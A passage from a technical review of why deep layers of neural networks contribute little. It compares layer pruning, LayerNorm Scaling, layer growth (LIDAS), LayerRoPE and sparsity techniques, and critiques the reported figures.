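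The measures are noisy, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the smallest reasoning model, the KL measure put the effective depth at 7% of the layers on GSM8K, 75% on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME. The GSM8K figure would mean that the model does almost all its work on those problems in its first two layers, which is surely wrong given the other two figures. Small differences between models or tasks therefore mean little, but a large and consistent increase in depth would probably have been visible.

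### From removable to useless

The late layers of a language model serve the training objective even if no later layer uses their results. Training rewards accurate probabilities, and skipping these layers changes the model's predictions for the current token, which are its only output. Yet these layers would look nearly idle by both the causal score and the depth score. Csordás and colleagues still find it wasteful that models use so many layers to match probabilities, since most applications depend only on the few likeliest tokens.

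Multiple-choice accuracy can hide the damage done by pruning layers. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1. If pruning changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, the model still chooses correctly, but its loss on the question rises from 0.36 to 0.92. In GSM8K, by contrast, the model has to write out a solution, and one wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

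But the format can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag is also multiple choice and accuracy on it fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues also had the pruned models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat at first. They take this as support for their view that deeper layers matter for reasoning. This view seems to conflict with the finding that harder problems don't use more depth, but both could be true if models use the late layers in mathematics to choose the exact next token, at every level of difficulty, rather than to carry out additional steps.

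Removing one layer at a time can also underestimate what the layers do together. In the earlier example, the sign of a component of −0.5 decided between two words. Suppose two late layers each add 1 to that component, bringing it to 1.5. Removing either layer leaves it at 0.5 and the choice unchanged, but removing both returns it to −0.5 and reverses the choice. Each layer looks redundant because the other is enough to keep the component positive, much as the blocks of ResNet-152 seemed individually dispensable on ImageNet.

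Removing a layer can also overstate its importance. The next layer receives a stream unlike any it saw in training, and its response may do more damage than the loss of the removed layer's computation. This effect can be large with Gromov and colleagues' simplest pruning method, which removes the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring any angles. Before healing, accuracy on multiple-choice questions quickly fell towards chance. After healing, it was close to that of models pruned by the more careful method. Gromov and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly repairs the mismatch where the layers were joined, although the remaining layers could also have learned to do some of the missing work.

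If a layer adds nearly the same large vector to every input, replacing the layer with a linear fit that includes a constant term disrupts the network less than skipping it. The fit preserves that vector, so the layers above still receive the kind of input they were trained on.

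## Training experiments that act on a layer diagnosis

Removing a layer from a trained network shows how much the network depends on it, but not whether the network would have been better if the layer had done more. To test that, researchers train new networks with a different design or training procedure. QK-Clip, for example, changes the training of attention heads, and TempBalance changes learning rates. Such a change may improve the final model and make the diagnosed layers more useful. Even if it does both, the improvement may have another cause, such as extra computation, more parameters or a better learning rate.

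### Matching a convolutional network to its images

Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, turned the receptive-field explanation of tail patterns into a design rule. They define the border layer as the first layer $l$ for which

$$r_{l-1} > i$$

where $r_{l-1}$ is the receptive field of the layer's input and $i$ is the width of the image. From this layer on, they predict, probe accuracy stops improving. In VGG-16 with 32-pixel photographs, this is the eighth convolutional layer, where the tail begins. An engineer can find it before training, because the calculation needs only the filter sizes, the strides and the image size.

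The prediction held on CIFAR-10 and on a second dataset with images of the same size. In a network with parallel paths, a layer has several receptive fields. To find out which one determines the border, Richter and colleagues built networks in which each block had one path with 3-pixel filters and one with 7-pixel filters. Probe accuracy stopped improving at the border calculated from the smallest receptive field. A residual connection is a path that adds nothing to the receptive field, which is why the border comes later in a ResNet.

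Their simplest redesign replaces the border layer and everything after it with a small classifier. They trained each shortened network ten times. Average test accuracy rose for every VGG, ResNet and parallel-path network they tried, while parameter count and computation fell, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. They didn't cut the networks at other depths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the border is the best place to cut. The new classifier may also account for some of the improvement.

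The other redesign keeps the late layers and makes them useful. A standard ResNet begins with two steps that each halve the width and height of the image, which suits large photographs. Removing both steps makes every later receptive field four times smaller. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.61% to 91.95%, and its computation per image rose from 0.04 to 0.56 billion operations. ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 82.76% to 92.21%. Its computation reportedly rose from 0.76 to 1.16 billion operations, but the first figure is probably a misprint for 0.076. Without the two steps, every later layer works on 16 times as many positions, so computation should rise by about as large a factor as it did for ResNet-18.

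Before the change, the deeper network was almost two points worse than the shallower one. Afterwards it was slightly better, as one would expect if its extra layers had become useful. The fourteenfold increase in computation could also explain the improvement, but the experiments in *Size Matters* count against this. Enlarging the photographs to 224 pixels raised ResNet-18's accuracy by a similar amount. Enlarging them to 1,024 pixels took far more computation but gave much lower accuracy, so the fit between the image and the receptive field evidently matters in its own right.

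The border rule doesn't apply to transformers, because even the first layer can attend to every token the mask allows. Weak late layers in a language model therefore need a different explanation.

### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of deeper layers to Pre-LN, which lets the variance of the residual stream grow with depth. They tested this by training two language models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. Removing almost any layer after the first did little harm in the Pre-LN model, whereas the early layers were the ones that mattered least in the Post-LN model. The normalisation therefore seems to determine where the weak layers are. But the two models had perplexities of 26.73 and 26.95, so the location of the weak layers hardly affected the quality of the model.

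Their treatment, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of each normalisation step in layer $\ell$ by a fixed factor:

$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\;\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_\ell)$$

Layer 1 receives its usual input, layer 4 receives half and layer 16 a quarter. Smaller inputs lead to smaller outputs, so the stream grows more slowly. The method adds no parameters and has no setting to tune.

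Sun and colleagues also compared it with scaled initialisation, a common practice that starts some of the weights in an $L$-layer model smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2L}$. The table gives perplexities:

| | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.2B | 3.9B | 6.0B | 8.9B |
| Pre-LN | 26.73 | 21.92 | 19.58 | 17.02 |
| Pre-LN with scaled initialisation | 26.04 | 20.98 | – | – |
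| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 | 18.20 | 15.71 |
| Both | 25.80 | 20.79 | – | – |

A separate set of runs covered five models of up to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Scaling lowered the loss at every size, from 2.69 to 2.50 for the largest model.

The benefit lasted through fine-tuning. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 36.9% to 43.1% for the 250-million-parameter model and from 43.0% to 44.9% for the 1-billion-parameter one. Almost half of the smaller model's gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the ordinary model scored 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

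Another way to act on a diagnosis is to fine-tune only the layers that seem to matter most. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that early layers contain more outliers and concluded that these layers are more critical for fine-tuning. A fair test would compare fine-tuning the layers with the most outliers against fine-tuning an equal number of layers chosen at random.

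The evidence that LayerNorm Scaling repairs the late layers comes from the 130-million-parameter model. Removing a late layer did more damage with scaling than without it, and the damage from removing a layer varied less across the network. Neighbouring layers also produced less similar activations. Sun and colleagues report angular distances above 0.6 for most layers, but 0.6 in their formula is an angle of 108 degrees, which would mean that most layers rotate the residual stream by more than a right angle. They may have rescaled the distances, which would make the figures for the two models hard to compare.

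Lower variance, the proposed cause of the gain, explains only part of it. Scaled initialisation alone delivered about 70% of the improvement at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million, even though variance in the late layers still grew a great deal during training, as it did in the ordinary model. Variance at the final layer reached about 175 in the ordinary model, while LayerNorm Scaling held it to about 25.

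For engineers who already use scaled initialisation, switching to LayerNorm Scaling would have lowered the smallest model's perplexity by only 0.28. That difference could be chance. When Sun and colleagues applied the scaling factor before the normalisation, which divides it out, perplexity rose by 0.24, though it should not have changed. The advantage was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, where perplexity was 19.30 with scaled initialisation and 17.28 with LayerNorm Scaling. Combining the two methods gave no benefit at 130 million parameters and was clearly worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone at 250 million, so Sun and colleagues recommend removing scaled initialisation.

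It is also unclear why the treatment should make late layers contribute more. Suppose again that 64 layers add independent vectors of norm 1. The stream then has a norm of 8, and the next layer's output, also of norm 1, is 12.5% as long. If scaling divides layer $\ell$'s output by $\sqrt{\ell}$, the squared norms become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They add up to 4.7, so the stream has a norm of 2.2. The next output has a norm of 0.124, only 5.7% of the stream's.

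The measured variances suggest the same thing. In the 130-million-parameter model, which has 12 layers, scaling made the standard deviation of the final stream about 2.6 times smaller and the last layer's normalised input 3.5 times smaller. With unchanged weights, that layer would respond slightly less to a change in the stream than before. Training can find weights that compensate, so if the late layers do contribute more, it is because of what they learned and not the slower-growing stream alone.

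The best place for the factor also varies between models. In the language model, scaling the outputs of the attention and feed-forward networks should also slow the growth of the residual stream, but it reduced perplexity only to 26.53, a smaller improvement than scaling after the normalisation gave. In an image transformer, scaling the outputs raised accuracy from 67.91% to 68.75%, while scaling after the normalisation lowered it to 66.43%.

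### Tests by rival groups

Two other groups have tested LayerNorm Scaling as a competitor to methods of their own. Kapl and colleagues propose LIDAS, which adds layers during training. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, propose learned gains that depend on a layer's position. The table shows the largest model on which each group compared LayerNorm Scaling with Pre-LN:

| | Sun and colleagues | Kapl and colleagues | Srivastava and Kanan |
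|---|---|---|---|
| Method the group proposes | LayerNorm Scaling | LIDAS | LayerRoPE |
| Parameters | 7B | 1.7B | 6.7B |
| Training tokens per parameter | 2.9 | 235 | 1.7 |
| Loss with Pre-LN | 2.69 | 1.96 | 2.545 |
| Loss with LayerNorm Scaling | 2.50 | 1.97 | 2.464 |

The losses come from different datasets, so they can be compared only within each column. In every case, the group's own method did at least as well as the alternatives.

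Some evidence suggests that LayerNorm Scaling does more than speed up learning, and that its advantage lasts in long runs. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the scaled model learned more slowly at first and pulled ahead later. Srivastava and Kanan trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 80 tokens per parameter, with a separately estimated learning rate for each method. LayerNorm Scaling still did better than Pre-LN, averaging 50.9% accuracy on seven tests against 48.0%.

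Weight decay may be part of the explanation. Srivastava and Kanan trained without it. Muhtar and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowers the variance of the final layer, so a model trained without it probably has more excess variance for the scaling to remove. If Kapl and colleagues used scaled initialisation, that could also have hidden a benefit in their models.

Kapl and colleagues' other finding counts more against the proposed explanation. At both sizes they tested, the model with LayerNorm Scaling used its late layers less than the ordinary model did. It had a lower depth score, which reflects each layer's influence on future tokens, and its predictions, as read from intermediate layers with the tuned lens, settled earlier. This seems to contradict the layer-removal results from the 130-million-parameter model, although the depth score, unlike removal, doesn't detect late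 layers that only adjust the next token's probabilities.

### Growing a network during training

Kapl and colleagues improved a model's use of its depth by adding layers during training, without targeting variance. They trained a shallow model, inserted four layers in the middle, trained it again, and repeated this until it reached its full 24 layers. The new layers start as exact copies of existing ones and then diverge.

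An earlier method, MIDAS, divides the model into blocks of four layers and copies the middle block, or the one just before the middle if the number of blocks is even. LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle, so the two methods differ only when the number of blocks is even. For an eight-layer model, MIDAS copies layers 1–4 and produces the order 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. LIDAS copies layers 3–6 and produces 1 2 3 4 5 6 3 4 5 6 7 8.

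The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models include a set of mathematical word problems and a set of "reasoning primitives", which are artificial tasks such as keeping track of the values of variables:

| | Loss | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.75% | 34.84% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.00% | 44.38% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07% | 40.88% |
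| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59% | 47.34% |

The grown models also trained 29% faster because they had fewer layers for much of the run. Their depth scores were higher than the ordinary model's, especially on mathematics, and removing late layers reduced their performance more. Growth improved both the reasoning results and the diagnosed layers but not the loss, which suggests that idle late layers did little to worsen the ordinary model's next-token prediction.

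The reasoning gains may still have a cause other than better depth use. LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on reasoning primitives by 9.5 points, more than MIDAS did, while lowering the depth score. A model can therefore evidently get better at the primitives without using its late layers more. Kapl and colleagues write that the method's benefits disappear at this size, which is true of the loss but not of the primitives score. LayerNorm Scaling also lowered performance on word problems, and both this drop and the gain on primitives remained after further training on mathematical text.

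Copying layers is another possible explanation. The middle layers of the grown models formed a repeating pattern in blocks of four, with the attention contribution rising from the first layer of each block to the last. Kapl and colleagues compare this to a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. Repeating a useful computation might help with multi-step problems wherever in the network it happens. Separating the two explanations would require growing a model without copying, or copying layers in an ordinary model from the start.

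The grown models also show how much a diagnosis can depend on its measure. They tolerated swaps of whole four-layer blocks better than the ordinary model did, while reversing the order of four layers hurt them badly. Muhtar and colleagues would take tolerance of swaps as a sign of redundancy, but in these models it came with greater use of the late layers.

### LayerRoPE and a larger residual stream

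Srivastava and Kanan reject the idea that the stream should be kept small. They examined the learned scales in the normalisation steps of 16 published language models. In most of them, the scales that feed the feed-forward networks grew with depth and changed direction steadily from layer to layer. The pattern was unclear in three models, and in the normalisation before attention. They interpret the pattern as a code for each layer's position in the network. It also fits what Franke and colleagues suspect, which is that later layers use these scales to keep influencing the stream as it grows.

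LayerRoPE builds such a pattern in. All layers share one vector of scales, and layer $\ell$, counting from 0, multiplies it by

$$e^{\alpha}(\ell+1)^{\beta}$$

where training adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The method also rotates pairs of entries in the vector by an angle that depends on the layer, much as many language models encode a token's position. It applies one such set of scales to what attention and feed-forward networks read from the stream and another to what they write back. In the main language-model experiments $\beta$ starts at −0.5, which gives the same decline with depth as LayerNorm Scaling. The difference is that training can change it.

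After training, the LayerRoPE models scaled down what each layer reads from the residual stream and scaled up what it writes back. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the stream's variance ended up four times that of ordinary Pre-LN and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. With 6.7 billion parameters, the losses were 2.377 for LayerRoPE, 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.545 for Pre-LN. Both methods beat Pre-LN even though LayerRoPE raises the variance and LayerNorm Scaling lowers it, so the size of the variance is probably not what limits Pre-LN's performance. Srivastava and Kanan add that the learned scales in models with LayerNorm Scaling largely undo its fixed factor.

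They also tested very deep models, with 48 to 512 layers but a width of only 128. With LayerNorm Scaling, the loss got worse beyond 96 layers, even at the best learning rate, whereas ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers. LayerRoPE improved almost steadily up to 512 layers and had the lowest loss at every depth. This is a poor result for LayerNorm Scaling, which is meant to make depth useful. But these models are extremely narrow, and deeper than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. LayerNorm Scaling would multiply the input to that model's last layer by 0.18, compared with 0.05 in the 384-layer model. The result is a reason not to use the method in unusually deep networks, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

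The training recipe may favour LayerRoPE. Srivastava and Kanan trained without weight decay or gradient clipping (which limits the size of each update), both of which usually help to stabilise training. LayerRoPE tolerated much higher learning rates than the other methods, which might have caught up somewhat with these safeguards. The rotation's separate contribution is also uncertain. In a 134-million-parameter model that also normalises each sublayer's output, the complete method reduced the loss by 0.047 and the magnitude factor alone reduced it by 0.037. The remaining 0.010 is smaller than some of the standard deviations across random seeds, which were as high as 0.016.

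Most of this evidence concerns the loss and the size of the residual stream, neither of which shows whether the late layers contribute more. There is therefore stronger evidence that LayerRoPE improves training than that it repairs particular layers.

### Sparsity and depth

Muhtar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LayerNorm Scaling, keep the original diagnosis but look for remedies among techniques that developers already use for other reasons. They began by measuring the problem. They trained four models of the same width on 10 billion tokens each, and counted the useful layers by replacing each in turn with a linear fit:

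| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Useful layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9B | 13.72 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.2B | 13.65 | 13 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 1.7B | 13.53 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 2.3B | 13.47 | 18 | 0.56 |

The shares in the last column follow from the published counts but differ from the paper's text, which says that usefulness fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. The 0.75 figure may belong to the 16-layer model, since two other passages give it for that depth. In both sets of figures, the share of useful layers is lower in the 32-layer model than in the 12-layer one, but their number is higher, rising from 12 to 18 by the table's counts or from 9 to 17 by the text's shares.

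The deepest model has about 2.6 times as many parameters as the shallowest, but its perplexity is only 0.25 lower. This small gain could be due to a shortage of data rather than to the added depth itself, because the 32-layer model saw only about four tokens per parameter. Training a wider 12-layer model with 2.3 billion parameters on the same text would show whether adding parameters as width lowers perplexity more than adding them as depth.

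Muhtar and colleagues suggest that sparsity slows the growth of variance and so keeps late layers useful. They use the word broadly, for anything that reduces the number of connections or values that take part in a computation. Weight decay pushes many weights close to zero. Training on longer texts makes attention ignore a larger share of the tokens. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share their keys and values, and mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. They tested each in 16-layer models:

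| Change | Perplexity | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | 15.63 to 14.83 | 12 to 13 |
| Training texts from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 18.51 to 14.51 | 11 to 13 |
| All 16 heads share keys and values | 14.52 to 14.47 | 13 to 14 |
| Mixture of experts, 1B parameters active | 14.52 to 13.82 | 13 to 15 |

Each change also lowered the variance of the final layer. But the number of useful layers rose by only one or two, and each change has a more familiar explanation for its effect on perplexity. Longer texts give a model more context to learn from. The mixture-of-experts model has seven times as many parameters as the dense model it beat. Its stated advantage is more than 2 points of perplexity, but the reported results show 0.70 for this pair and 1.67 for a smaller pair. Sharing keys and values halved the variance but left perplexity almost unchanged.

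Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the variance further but increased perplexity to 15.55, so lower variance no longer meant a better model. At 3.0 the model collapsed, with a perplexity of 773, yet 10 of its 16 layers still counted as useful. The usefulness score compares each layer with the model's own loss, so it doesn't measure whether the layers' computation is any good. In another test, scaled initialisation cut the final variance from about 3,000 to 2,000, but the number of useful layers stayed the same and the loss didn't change meaningfully.

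The full recipe combines the techniques in a 32-layer model. Muhtar and colleagues compared it with a wider 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, which averages 39.5% on HellaSwag and a set of school science questions. Going to 32 layers with the same number of parameters lowered accuracy by half a point and the useful share from 0.75 to 0.53. Longer training texts brought accuracy to 40.0%, and weight decay of 0.3 brought it to 41.4%, with a useful share of 0.63. Adding shared keys and values and a mixture of experts raised the useful share to 0.75 and accuracy to 44.1%, the reported gain of 4.6 points over the 16-layer model.

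More than half of that gain came with the last step, which was not a like-for-like comparison. The final model has 64 experts in every layer and uses eight for each token. Its published dimensions imply about 1.2 billion active parameters but several times as many in total. The 1.9 points gained before that step are a fairer figure for a dense model. At that stage, the 32-layer model was more accurate than the 16-layer one, although a smaller share of its layers was useful.

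Muhtar and colleagues also did not report the accuracy of a 16-layer model trained with all the same techniques, so their results do not link the recipe's accuracy gain to depth. In their sensitivity test, lengthening the training texts from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens added one useful layer to both the 16-layer model (from 12 to 13) and the 32-layer model (from 18 to 19), which hints that the 16-layer model would have gained just as much from the full recipe.
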